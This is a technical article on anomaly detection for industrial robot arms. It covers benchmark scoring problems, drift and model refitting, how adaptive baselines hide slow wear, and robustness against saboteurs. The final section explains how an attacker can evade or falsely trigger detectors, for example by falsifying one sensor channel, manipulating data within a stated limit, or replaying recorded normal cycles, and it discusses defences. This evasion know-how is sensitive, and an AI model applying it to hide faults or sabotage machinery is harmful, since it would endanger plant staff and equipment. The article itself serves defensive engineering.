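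Several replacements keep the idea that one alarm can be enough. One rule, proposed in the 2021 study, gives credit for a whole fault only if the detector flags a set share of it, such as 20%. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another that counts a fault as detected only if the first flag comes within a fixed number of readings. With a limit of 20 readings, the random program above would get credit for 18% of faults instead of 99%. The same survey recommends a composite score that counts recall by fault and precision by reading. It would give the random program about 0.095. The rule with a time limit is the most relevant for an alarm that stops the arm, since a late alarm doesn't help.

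### What newer benchmarks do

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos (2024) addressed problems with both the test data and the scoring. They found datasets in which one spike was labelled an anomaly but a similar one was not, most anomalies came at the end of the recording, or there were unrealistically many anomalies. Four people, helped by detection algorithms, selected 1,070 recordings from 40 datasets to form a new benchmark, TSB-AD. Its main measure, VUS-PR, averages the area under the precision-recall curve over several tolerance margins around each anomaly, so a detector that reacts slightly early or late is penalised only slightly.

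The AUROC can look excellent when anomalies are rare, so the TSB-AD benchmark paper avoids relying on it. In one of the paper's examples, the AUROC is 0.97 although the detector missed two anomalies. Simple methods did well on the benchmark. Principal component analysis, applied to short windows, came first among 40 methods on single-channel recordings. On multichannel recordings, it was in the top three, along with two neural networks. Newer work has begun to evaluate detectors this way. *PaAno* (2026), for example, uses TSB-AD and drops point adjustment.

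Better measures don't prevent selective reporting. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) gave random detectors several attempts and kept only the best, much as a researcher might train a network from many random starting values and publish only the best run. The main test used 250 recordings with one short anomaly each. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of the recordings, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. For the VUS-PR, the share rose only from 2% to 8%, because a random detector's precision stays near zero when anomalies are very rare. On one of the other datasets, however, the VUS-PR share reached 25%.

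The AUROC results on robots in earlier sections come from many anomalous runs, so they are less likely to be due to luck than a result based on a single anomaly. It still matters how many attempts were made to get them. The reservoir results on toy-car sounds are strong on this point because they are averaged over 50 random networks.

Another gap in the tests concerns the main reason for using several channels together, which is to catch anomalies that appear only as a changed relation between channels. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (Pinet, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight widely used datasets from water plants, spacecraft, computer servers and solar weather. None of the 373 anomalies long enough to test was of this kind. In every case, at least one channel also moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average.

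That criterion is easy to meet, because one extreme reading in any channel is enough. If readings from 38 channels were independent and normally distributed, about 10% of instants without an anomaly would include such a reading. But Pinet and colleagues also measured how long the deviations lasted. In six of the eight datasets, at least half of the anomalies had a deviating channel for 89% to 100% of their duration, far more than chance would produce. With much stricter thresholds, at most 34 of the 373 anomalies appeared only in the relations between channels.

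A detector can therefore do well on all eight datasets without noticing a reading like (2, −2), in which only the relation between the two motor currents is abnormal. To test this, Pinet and colleagues generated artificial signals and altered them so that each channel kept its usual range of values but the relations between channels broke. Models that combined channels found these anomalies, while models that treated each channel separately did no better than guessing. An engineer can run a similar test on the example arm by replacing the third joint's current in a normal window with the same joint's current recorded at another point in the work cycle. The joint really produces all these values, so only a detector that has learned how the currents move together should raise an alarm.

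## Drift: when normal behaviour changes after installation

Test results describe a robot as it was during the tests. Over the following year, a technician may regrease a joint, the plant may fit a heavier gripper, and temperatures may fall in winter. Drift is a lasting change of this sort, either in the data that reach the detector or in what counts as normal.

What an engineer has to do depends on this difference. Suppose the example arm spends 90% of its day on program 12 and 10% on program 15, and the normal recordings cover both. The detector wrongly flags 0.01% of windows from program 12 and 0.2% from program 15, whose movements vary more, which makes about 25 false alarms a day. If orders change and the plant swaps the two shares, the detector raises about 156 a day, although every movement was already in the recordings. The inputs have changed but normal behaviour hasn't, so a separate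 threshold for each program solves the problem.

Fitting a gripper that weighs a kilogram more changes the robot's normal motor currents. Currents that would have indicated a jam last week are now normal, and last week's normal currents would now suggest that the gripper has come off. Changing the threshold can't fix this, so the engineer needs new recordings.

Luys and Verbeke (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps*, use "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change that makes the model's learned concept irrelevant. They also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. It can happen suddenly, move slowly from one state to another, alternate between old and new behaviour before settling, or recur, for example each winter.

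### What changes on a robot

| Cause | Usual course | Should the detector accept the new data as normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Returns every day and every winter | Yes, within the declared range |
| New grease | Sudden drop in friction, then slow change | Yes, once the joint has run in |
| Wear | Slow, in one direction | No, because staff want to know about it |
| New tool or heavier part | Sudden | Yes, if the controller has the right weight and centre of gravity |
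| Repair, such as a new gearbox or sensor | Sudden | Yes, after an inspection |
| Software update | Sudden, sometimes only in timing or scaling | Yes, after someone has checked the signals |

The condition on new tools matters because a mistake made while changing a tool lasts as long as the new tool is in use. One of the faults in *FactoryNet* is a wrong centre of gravity in the controller's settings, which makes the arm compensate wrongly for gravity. If a technician made that mistake while installing a new gripper and an engineer then refitted the detector, the detector would treat the mistake as normal from then on.

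Rare but normal operations can look like drift too. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020), an early study of the problem, describes an example in recordings from a water-treatment testbed. A backup pump stayed in one state throughout the training data, then entered a second, equally normal state in the test data. A sensor in the same plant read 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre during training and 168 to 267 afterwards.

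### Too many alarms, or too few

Suppose a model predicts the motor current of the arm's second joint, and the detector raises an alarm when the measured current exceeds the prediction by more than 0.5 amperes. In normal operation, the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 A. A certain fault adds 0.7 A to the measured current.

| Condition of the joint | Average error without a fault | False alarm rate | Share of windows flagged during the fault |
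|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0 | 0.04% | 91% |
| Stiffer grease | +0.3 A | 9% | over 99.9% |
| Fresh grease | −0.3 A | almost 0 | 25% |

Staff will notice the stiff grease within an hour, because the detector flags one window in eleven. Nobody complains about the fresh grease, because fewer alarms look like good news, but the detector now misses three-quarters of the windows it should flag.

Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, call this second effect "blinding". They had a total of 162 years of measurements from 45 propulsion motors on 15 ships, and a model that predicted the temperature of each motor's windings. On several ships the prediction errors had suddenly shifted, in one case from being centred on zero to being centred on about −7 °C. The cause was maintenance work that had changed how the motors were cooled.

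To measure the damage, they added 1,000 simulated overheating faults to each of three versions of the real data, with the downward shifts left in place, reversed, or removed. The table compares a detector that never adapts with one that subtracts a slow running average of its own recent errors.

| Drift | Adaptation | False alarms | Missed faults | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
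| None | None | 13 | 66 | 73 min |
| None | Running average | 4 | 57 | 73 min |
| Upward | None | 189 | 58 | 65 min |
| Upward | Running average | 4 | 95 | 72 min |
| Downward | None | 4 | 68 | 82 min |
| Downward | Running average | 4 | 30 | 73 min |

Untreated upward drift produced 189 false alarms in roughly 67 motor-years of test data. Untreated downward drift more than doubled the missed faults, from 30 to 68, and delayed the typical alarm by nine minutes. Comparing the 68 with the 66 misses in the drift-free case would be misleading, because a cooler motor takes longer to reach the failure temperature, which leaves more time to catch the fault. A fair comparison is between detectors on the same motors.

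In the same comparison, adapting to upward drift removed nearly all the false alarms but raised the number of missed faults from 58 to 95. Without adaptation, the drift had in effect lowered the alarm threshold, and adaptation removed that extra sensitivity.

### Detecting drift without labels

A drift test compares recent data with a reference. It can't count the detector's mistakes, because once the detector is in use, no labels show which windows of data were really normal.

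Tracking the distribution of the anomaly scores uses the fewest resources of any method. The device counts how many scores fall into each of 50 ranges, which takes 200 bytes a day. If an engineer set the threshold to flag 0.1% of normal windows, the example arm should flag about 86 a day. If it flags 300 a day for a week, the cause is either a persistent fault or drift. The counts below the threshold are just as useful, because they are the only sign of trouble in the fresh-grease case.

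A two-sample test makes the comparison formal. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{ref}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s)\right|,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. With $n$ independent scores in each sample, a gap above about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ arises by chance only 5% of the time. For 500 scores in each, the limit is 0.086. The test needs 4 KB of memory and a little over eight minutes to collect a fresh sample. Run back to back, it happens 173 times a day and reports nearly nine drifts a day on an arm that hasn't changed. Larger samples cause a different problem. With a whole day of scores in each, the limit drops to 0.0065, and the test reacts to differences too small to affect any alarm. An engineer should therefore require a minimum size of change as well as statistical significance.

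The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and suits small changes that persist. For standardised errors $z_t$ it keeps a running total,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

and reports a drift when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $H$. The allowance $k$ drains the total while the errors hover around zero. With $k = 0.5$ and $H = 5$, and independent bell-shaped errors, a lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about 10 samples to detect, and a false report comes about once in 930 samples. On one-second samples that is a false report every quarter of an hour. On daily averages it is one in two and a half years, but detection then takes 10 days.

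A CUSUM test works poorly on raw robot data. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues point out that it assumes a steady signal, so an arm that switches between waiting, moving and holding triggers an alarm at every transition. Giving the test one number per completed work cycle, or per day and program, avoids this.

A control chart of a running average is an alternative with the same kind of memory. It updates an average $a_t = (1-w)\,a_{t-1} + w\,z_t$ and reports drift when the average leaves a fixed band, usually $\pm 3\sqrt{w/(2-w)}$. For $w = 0.1$ the band is $\pm 0.69$, and a shift of one standard deviation typically crosses it after about 11 samples. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a drift detector for very large datasets, built from classical control methods of this sort. It was more likely than earlier methods to catch a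 real drift when computing power was limited.

| Test on the example arm | Working memory | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Daily counts of scores, today and reference | 400 bytes | 1 day |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, 500 scores in each sample | 4 KB | 8 minutes |
| CUSUM, up and down, on daily averages of 24 channels | 192 bytes | 10 days for one standard deviation |
| Running-average chart on the same averages | 96 bytes | 11 days for one standard deviation |

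Design details can change these figures a great deal. Tveten and Stakkeland also tried a CUSUM that considers changes starting one to seven days ago. As they describe it, the device subtracts old errors from its sums one at a time, so it has to store a week of errors, which takes about 240 KB for six temperature sensors read once a minute. The running average in the table of ship results needs under 6 KB, even with a four-hour memory of past values. It also gave fewer false alarms, 4 against 9 or 10, with about the same number of missed faults.

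Luys and Verbeke designed their test for small devices. A neural network compresses each reading to two numbers, and the device compares them with the centre of the known readings. To catch slow drift, it also updates the centre with new data and compares it with the old one. In their trial, a motor with a vibration sensor switched three times between 10 and 30 revolutions a second. The test detected all three changes. A competing method, which constantly trains a classifier to tell old data from new, detected two. Every change was sudden, so the trial did not test the check for slow drift. The program used about 224 KB on a laptop, more than twice the memory of the NUCLEO board in the reservoir experiments. Luys and Verbeke leave microcontrollers to future work.

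These tests, like the detector, can't identify the cause, so someone has to check the maintenance log or the arm before deciding that the new data are normal.

### What the robot has to send back

Most of that checking can start from summaries. Every hour, the example arm could send its score counts (200 bytes), the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each channel (384 bytes), and the correlations between all 276 pairs of channels (1,104 bytes). That adds up to 40 KB a day. The correlations take the most space, but they are needed to detect a change in the relation between two currents.

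The arm should send the summaries separately for each program, or a change in the production mix will look like drift. Each summary should include the program number, tool, payload setting, software version and hall temperature. When a summary changes, an engineer can use the randomly timed raw recordings described earlier to investigate.

Refitting takes far more data, about 2 GB for the six hours of recordings needed to cover the arm's operating conditions. Someone can collect that over the factory network or on a memory card.

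Federated learning avoids moving the recordings. As *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) describes it, a central computer gives each device the same starting model, the devices train it on their own data, and they share only the model's parameters. This reduces network traffic and keeps production data private, but it also makes the data hard to inspect. If one of twenty arms had a worn gearbox during training, an engineer couldn't see that from the parameters.

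### Refit, adapt or leave alone

A fixed model is the easiest to test and document, and is a reasonable choice for an arm that runs one program in a heated hall. It fails in the two ways shown above as soon as normal behaviour changes.

Many firms refit their models on a schedule, such as every month. Tveten and Stakkeland say this is probably the most common approach in practice. They note that drift can go uncorrected until the next refit, and that a refit soon after a change mixes old and new behaviour in the training data. Refitting when a test detects drift avoids the wait and needless refits, but depends on how well the test works.

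An older comparison, *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024), favours refitting on a schedule. It used internet traffic and server data. On the traffic data, a fixed recurrent autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.37. Refitting it whenever a test found drift gave 0.41, and refitting it every week on the latest data gave 0.46. On the server data, the two kinds of refitting scored almost the same (0.36 and 0.37), while the fixed model scored 0.31. But the score of a simpler detector based on frequency analysis fell from 0.25 to 0.19 when the weekly refits discarded old data. The recordings lasted two months at most and contained no machinery, so they provide little evidence about how often to refit a robot's detector.

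The most relevant robot experiment supports automatic refits. Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-Based Anomaly Detection for Under-Constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots*, studied a small platform that hangs from four motor-driven cables. While the platform holds still, the detector reads the four motor torques 100 times a second and computes their Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster of normal readings. The threshold is the largest distance measured during a short calibration at the start of the session. When the one-second average distance is between 75% and 100% of the threshold, the software refits the clusters to the latest readings it classified as normal.

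The team ran 14 tests lasting from 45 minutes to 20 hours, with a fan as the source of anomalies. Averaged over the tests, the detector raised no alarm for 53.8% of the calm time without refits and 95.4% with them. In one ten-hour test, refits raised this share from 0.2% to 99.7%. Both versions detected all the wind. Garrido and colleagues suggest temperature as a cause of the drift, even though they had warmed up the motors and kept the laboratory at about 20 °C.

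That is strong evidence that drift can make a fixed detector unusable within hours, and that refitting can prevent this. Even with refitting, false alarms covered 4.6% of calm time, or 66 minutes a day, and about a quarter of calm time in the two worst tests. The fan switched on abruptly every time, so the experiment did not test slowly growing faults, where the refitting rule is weakest. A slow fault moves the distance into the band between 75% and 100% of the threshold, which triggers a refit, and the fault becomes part of the normal data. By contrast, a new gripper may push the distance straight past the threshold, where the rule never refits, so the alarm stays on until somebody recalibrates the detector.

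Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026), who work on compressors and other machines with a repeating cycle, propose a more cautious procedure. When a separate test finds that the operating conditions have changed, the detector stops making decisions, refits on data from the new conditions and then resumes. If the control system already reports setting changes, those reports can trigger the refit directly. They didn't test the procedure and list event-triggered refits as future work.

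Suspending decisions prevents many false alarms, but an arm that needs six hours of new recordings then has no detector for at least six hours. Worse, a serious fault can look like a change in conditions, and the detector would then switch itself off instead of reporting the fault. Simple limits on current and temperature should stay active throughout, and the operator's screen should show that the detector is refitting.

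Fitting may also take too much time and memory to do on the robot. On a workstation, Witulska and colleagues' method took about 32 seconds and 2.9 GB of memory with 500 training samples, and 70 seconds and 11 GB with 2,000. They recommend at least three full machine cycles of training data. Their simulated compressor has 1,190 samples per cycle, so three cycles would take roughly 20 GB if memory keeps growing at the same rate.

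Lighter models can update themselves continuously on the device. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 70 studies of learning on microcontrollers. The smallest systems fit in 8 KB, including one that corrects a motion sensor for temperature. The only real-world application the review found for data that keep drifting was sensor calibration. The anomaly detectors it covered learned what was normal once, at installation, and did not update afterwards, so there is little evidence yet on self-updating anomaly detectors at this scale.

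Pavan and colleagues also note that nobody can validate such a system before it runs in the field, because the model that will be running next month doesn't exist yet. Researchers instead play back a stored stream of data, using each sample first to test the model and then to update it. This tests the updating rule on only one possible history, and the rule will look excellent if that history contains no slow faults.

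Technicians can supply the judgement that automatic rules lack. In Abdelaty and colleagues' system, a technician marks an alarm as false, and the software adjusts only the part of the network that caused it. The adjustment took about 0.4 seconds on a computer with a graphics card. The method relies on the technician being right. With nearly 900 alarms a day, as in the first example of false alarms, somebody will soon mark a real fault as false, and the detector will stop reporting it.

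### How an adapting baseline hides a slow fault

The main difficulty with adaptation is that wear also causes a slow, lasting change in the data, so the detector can learn to treat a developing fault as normal. A short calculation gives the rate of change below which a fault goes undetected.

Let $x_t$ be a measurement, such as a joint's average current on day $t$, and let $b_t$ be a running average that gives weight $w$ to each new value. The detector compares each measurement with the average up to the day before:

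$$r_t = x_t - b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + w\,r_t.$$

Suppose a fault raises the measurement by $s$ every day, starting from a baseline of zero, so that $x_t = s\,t$. The next residual is then

$$r_{t+1} = x_t + s - (b_{t-1} + w\,r_t) = (1-w)\,r_t + s.$$

Each day the residual gains $s$ from the fault and loses $w\,r_t$ to the baseline. The two balance when $r = s/w$. Starting from $r_1 = s$, the full solution is

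$$r_t = \frac{s}{w}\left(1-(1-w)^t\right),$$

which approaches $s/w$ from below and never passes it. If the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds $h$, a fault with $s < w\,h$ never causes one, however long it continues.

For the example arm, take a threshold of 0.5 A and a weight of 0.1. Any fault that adds less than 0.05 A a day is invisible. A failing gearbox that adds 0.03 A a day looks like this:

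| Day | Total rise in current | Residual against the running average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 A | 0.12 A |
| 10 | 0.30 A | 0.20 A |
| 20 | 0.60 A | 0.26 A |
| 60 | 1.80 A | 0.30 A |

Against a baseline that stayed at zero, the alarm would have come on day 17.

A smaller weight lets the detector catch slower faults, but it prolongs the false alarms after a harmless change. If a new gripper adds 1 A, the residual takes 7 days to fall below the threshold with $w = 0.1$. With $w = 0.01$, the detector can catch faults that develop ten times more slowly, but the false alarms last 69 days.

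Scheduled refits have the same weakness. If an engineer sets the baseline every 30 days to the average of the last 30 days, the residual just before the next refit is 44.5 times the daily rise in current. Faults that raise the current by less than about 0.011 A a day go undetected, even though the current can rise by 4 A in a year. Calibrating at the start of every session, as the cable robot does, treats all the wear since the last session as normal. Thresholds that follow recent prediction errors, which the system of Abdelaty and colleagues also uses, hide slow faults by rising with them.

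The ship study shows how designers can choose the numbers deliberately. The one overheating fault that Tveten and Stakkeland analysed took about two hours from onset to failure, and they counted a change as drift only if it lasted more than a day. They gave their running average a half-life of 8 hours, the time in which an old value loses half its weight. They also set a lag of 4 hours, which keeps the latest four hours of data out of the baseline, so a two-hour fault ends before any of its data enters.

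With one reading a minute, a half-life of 8 hours means a weight $w$ of about 0.00144, and $1/w$ is about 690 minutes. The lag adds 240 minutes, so a steady rise leaves a residual of roughly 930 times the rise per minute. Tveten and Stakkeland's alarm score grows only when the residual exceeds 15 °C. Noise aside, the score would never grow for a motor that heats up by less than about 1 °C an hour. The simulated faults rose by 37 °C an hour, so the good results don't cover such slow heating. Tveten and Stakkeland state that they assume faults develop faster than drift. This is sensible for overheating windings but wrong for a robot's gears, because wear can take months, while a change of gripper can alter normal behaviour in minutes.

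### Keeping slow faults visible

An engineer can reduce the need to adapt the model by including harmless causes of change among its inputs. If the hall temperature is an input, the model can predict a higher current on a cold morning. The temperature of the joint is a riskier input, because a worn joint heats up through friction, and the model may then predict the unusual current from the fault's own heat and not flag it. The ship model used the temperature of the incoming cooling air, which a fault in the windings can hardly change.

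For recurring conditions, the robot can store a separate model for each tool or program and switch between them. Luys and Verbeke do this when their test detects that an earlier situation has returned. A robot can usually read which program is running from its controller, so it doesn't need to infer this from the data.

The most direct protection against faults that an adaptive model has learned to treat as normal is a frozen reference, a copy of the first approved model that never adapts. The adaptive model catches sudden faults without raising false alarms over seasonal changes, and the frozen one shows how far the arm's behaviour has drifted since installation.

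Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues use only a frozen reference. For each joint, they take the difference between commanded and measured torque and treat every three successive values as a point in a three-dimensional grid with 100 divisions per side. The cells that the joint visits during its first three months form the reference. Afterwards, the software reports the share of points that land in cells outside the reference, averaged over 5,000 readings, or about 17 minutes.

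On the five robots that failed, this indicator had an average rank correlation with time of 0.61, where 1 means a trend that never reverses. An autoencoder on the same data reached 0.42. The method processed a robot's whole history in 0.28 seconds on average. Five failures are too few to set a dependable alarm level, and at a correlation of 0.61 the trend still has many reversals. But unlike the cable-robot and ship experiments, the study follows real wear over years.

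A frozen reference also goes out of date when the arm gets a new task. One solution is a short test movement that is always the same and is done with an empty gripper. Staff run it once a week, as well as just before and just after each tool change. They attribute any difference between the before and after runs to the tool, and any change that builds up between tool changes to the arm.

A limit on total adaptation is a simpler safeguard, since it needs only one extra number per channel. Suppose the running average may move at most 0.4 A from its approved starting value. The failing gearbox pushes the average to that limit, where it stops, and the residual grows again. The alarm comes on day 31, when the total rise exceeds 0.9 A. That is two weeks later than with a frozen reference, but without the limit the alarm would never come. The limit has to be large enough to allow for normal winter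 changes, and only an engineer who has inspected the arm should reset it. Tveten and Stakkeland mention such limits as a simple extension of their method but didn't test them.

Physical limits need no model. In the ship study, a fixed alarm at 130 °C caught all 1,000 faults in every scenario, with at most one false alarm, but it typically came only 15 minutes before the temperature reached the failure point of 145 °C. A slow fault gives more warning, since a motor that heats up by 1 °C an hour takes 15 hours to get from 130 to 145 °C. The fixed limit therefore works best on the faults that the adaptive baseline hides, so it makes sense to use both. Choosing the limit takes some knowledge of the machine, though. Tveten and Stakkeland say they could set it as low as 130 °C only because they had detailed records of how the ships had run.

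These safeguards also make life harder for an attacker who changes a signal slowly on purpose.

### Updating the model under control

A refit replaces the model that the engineer tested, so the old test results no longer apply. The first step, before any fitting, is to check that the arm is healthy. Unless a technician has inspected it, or at least compared it with the frozen reference, the new recordings may contain the fault that caused the drift.

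The new model then goes through the same tests as the first one, on recordings that were not used to fit it. Old recordings of staged faults remain useful after a change of season or a software update that doesn't affect the signals. After a change of gripper, they no longer match the robot, so someone has to stage the important faults again. An adaptive detector needs one more test, in which the engineer adds a slow ramp to normal recordings, for instance 0.01 A a day, and notes how large the added offset gets before the detector raises an alarm.

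The engineer should compare each new version of the model with the first approved version as well as with the one it replaces. If each of ten updates lets the typical current rise by 5%, each update looks harmless, but together they allow a rise of 63%.

Release can happen in stages. The new model first runs beside the old one in shadow mode for at least three days, the minimum needed to support a claim of one false alarm a day. If the plant has many similar arms, one gets the new model first and the others follow after a week or two. A refit that worked on one arm may still fail on the next, because each arm has its own wear and tools.

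The old version should stay on the device so that staff can return to it in minutes. The model, scaling values and threshold have to change together, because an old threshold on a new model can silence the detector or set it off constantly. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since even the NUCLEO board has room for several copies of the small reservoir model. Going back doesn't help if the old model no longer fits the machine, as after a change of gripper. Staff then have to rely on the plain limits until a corrected model is ready.

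Each update needs a record of the version, the reason for the change, the recordings used, the state of the arm at the time, the test results, the new threshold and the person who approved it. The record also helps in deciding whether the update legally counts as a new product. No one can approve each version of a model that updates itself every minute, so its record has to cover the updating rule and its limits, and include copies of the model saved at regular intervals. If a gearbox fails in March, an engineer can load the copies from January and February to find out when the detector began to classify the fault as normal.

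## Adversarial robustness: when someone manipulates the data or the model

A saboteur can study the detector and then choose the changes it handles worst, whereas wear, cold weather and new tools change a robot's data in ways that don't depend on the detector. Results from staged faults and recorded drift are therefore poor evidence of how the detector would perform against a saboteur.

### What an opponent can reach, know and want

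A threat model describes what an opponent can reach, what they know and what they want. An opponent could interfere with the example arm at four points.

| Point of access | What the opponent could do there | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor or its cable | Falsify one channel or a few | A few minutes beside the arm |
| The network between controller and detector | Falsify every channel, or play back old data | A stolen password or an infected laptop |
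| The recordings used for training | Pass off a fault as normal behaviour | Access to the stored files, or to the arm during recording |
| The model file or update channel | Replace the model or raise its threshold, perhaps on many robots at once | The right to send updates |

An intruder will probably get in by an easier route than the arm itself. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik of the security firm ESET lists stolen credentials, the fleet management console and the update channel among them. ESET sells protection against such attacks, but his reasoning is sound, because one of these routes can give access to every machine on a site.

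Opponents also differ in what they know. One who has the model file can calculate how each reading affects the score. Others can train a similar model on similar data and hope that whatever fools the copy also fools the original.

An attacker may want to hide an event, which researchers call evasion, or to cause false alarms. If each alarm stops the example arm for two minutes, ten false alarms an hour reduce its output by a third. False alarms can also make evasion easier, because staff who no longer believe the detector may raise its threshold or switch it off. An attacker can pursue either aim by corrupting the data the model learns from, which is called poisoning.

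### Why random noise is a weak test

A simple robustness test adds random noise to the readings and checks that the anomaly scores barely change. This is a reasonable way to test whether the detector tolerates a noisy sensor, but it shows almost nothing about how the detector would handle deliberate manipulation.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 12,000 numbers in one window of the example arm, and every weight has the same size $a$ but may be positive or negative. If each number changes by 0.01 standard deviations in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by

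$$0.01 \times a \times \sqrt{12{,}000} \approx 1.1\,a.$$

An opponent who knows the signs of the weights can make every change push the same way:

$$0.01 \times a \times 12{,}000 = 120\,a.$$

That is 110 times as much, from changes of the same size. A random trial has less than a one in a trillion trillion chance of reaching even a tenth of this worst case, so repeating the noise test doesn't help. For small changes, most real models behave much like a weighted sum, and anyone who has the model file can compute the weights.

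*Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a defender slightly disturbs a machine's signals to spoil any model that an attacker trains on them. Here too, a disturbance calculated for this purpose caused larger errors in the attacker's model than random noise of equal strength.

### The worst case within a stated limit

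Robustness needs a limit, since an opponent who can change everything without restriction can always win. Let $s(x)$ be the score of a window $x$, and let $M$ be the set of changes $\delta$ that the threat model allows, such as any change at all to one channel, or up to 0.1 standard deviations in every channel. The measure of robustness is then the worst change in the score,

$$R(x) = \max_{\delta \in M} \left|s(x+\delta) - s(x)\right|,$$

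and a smaller value is better. In practice, an engineer wants to know two related numbers. If the lowest score an opponent can give a real anomaly is still above the threshold, no allowed manipulation can hide it. If the highest score they can give a normal window is still below the threshold, they can't turn it into a false alarm.

For the two motor currents from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.95, the reading (2, −2) has a squared distance of 160, far above the alarm limit of 13.8. Now suppose an opponent controls the second of these channels and can report any value $x_2$ they like. The distance is smallest when they report what the first current would lead the model to expect, $x_2 = 0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$:

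$$D^2(2,\,1.9) = \frac{4 - 7.22 + 3.61}{0.0975} = \frac{0.39}{0.0975} = 4.$$

The guaranteed distance falls from 160 to 4, and the alarm disappears.

The 4 is simply the square of the first reading, which is what a detector using only that channel would have computed. The same is true for any number of channels. If $x_T$ contains the standardised readings that the opponent can't alter, and $\hat\Sigma_{TT}$ is the part of the covariance matrix for those channels, the lowest distance they can achieve is

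$$\min D^2 = x_T^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_{TT}^{-1}\,x_T.$$

The guarantee depends only on the channels the opponent doesn't control, however well the model describes the others. If the first current is the only such channel, the alarm is certain only when that current is more than 3.7 standard deviations from its mean.

This detector is easier to trigger falsely than to evade. To hide the fault at (2, −2), the opponent has to move the second reading from −2 to about 0.92, a change of 2.9 standard deviations. When both currents are at their means, a change of 1.2 standard deviations is enough to cause a false alarm. The strong correlation that exposes the fault also makes the score sensitive to small falsifications.

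A sensor that the opponent can't tamper with restores much of the guarantee. Suppose the engineer clamps a separate current sensor around the third joint's motor cable and wires it directly to the detector. Even if this cheaper sensor's readings have a correlation of only 0.90 with the second joint's current, the reading (2, −2) has a squared distance of 80, as long as the second joint's reading is also genuine.

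Some faults leave little evidence in the data. In the study by Brockmann and colleagues, for instance, an attacker who falsified the torque readings could remove most traces of a lost can.

### Water plants, spacecraft and servers

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) used recordings from two water testbeds, small working plants that treat and distribute water. Their detector used a recurrent network to predict the plant's next state and a cumulative sum to add up the prediction errors. They assumed the attacker was an insider who had the whole model and could alter the data between the sensors and the controllers.

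On the treatment plant, altering the sensor readings by 1% cut the detector's accuracy from 89.40% to 52.38%. Altering them by 10% and also falsifying the states of valves and pumps cut it to 28.84%. This larger drop mostly reflects false alarms, since precision fell from 0.96 to 0.12 while recall only fell from 0.86 to 0.84. The smaller manipulation hid attacks better, lowering recall to 0.53.

The treatment plant also had 23 fixed rules, for example that a certain valve must be open 12 seconds after the tank level drops below a limit. These rules caught 88.12% of the manipulated data and brought accuracy back to 86.11%. But an opponent who saw only whether data passed or failed could search for valve and pump states that passed, and accuracy dropped again, to 39.56%.

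As a defence, Jia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise manipulated data. The classifiers were nearly perfect on the kind of manipulation they were trained on, but several did no better than guessing on other kinds. For instance, a classifier trained on 10% changes to the treatment plant's sensor data missed every 1% change.

*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) sets a tighter limit, allowing each reading to change by at most 0.1 standard deviations, which is too little to notice in most plots. The table shows the F1 scores of one detector, a graph neural network, under the stronger of the paper's two main attacks.

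| Recordings | No manipulation | Opponent has the model | Opponent has only a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| Computer servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

Keeping the model file secret therefore helps only a little, at least if the attacker has suitable training data, as Tariq and colleagues assumed. They also attacked a monitor that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute was using for a satellite. The attack raised the monitor's prediction errors as much as 40-fold and made it classify everything as anomalous. The monitor's developers reproduced the result on the deployed system and took it offline. The study discusses possible defences but doesn't test any.

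In both studies, the attacker could alter nearly every channel at every moment. On a robot, such an attacker would already control the link between the controller and the detector. Both studies used recorded data, and Jia and colleagues left open whether their manipulations would let someone damage a plant.

### Tests on robot arms

An intruder in that position could more simply record a normal work cycle and play it back while the arm does something else. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, hid its effects from the operators this way. The relations between the replayed channels are all genuine, so even a perfect model of them would raise no alarm.

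*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence on a Yaskawa arm that assembles a model rocket. An overhead camera, which the robot's controller can't influence, films the arm 30 times a second. Software estimates the six joint angles from each picture, subtracts them from the angles the controller reports, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the differences. The team fitted the model to ten normal cycles, then replayed normal joint data while the gripper went 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres too low. The detector reacted to all four deviations and began raising alarms almost immediately even at 0.2 centimetres.

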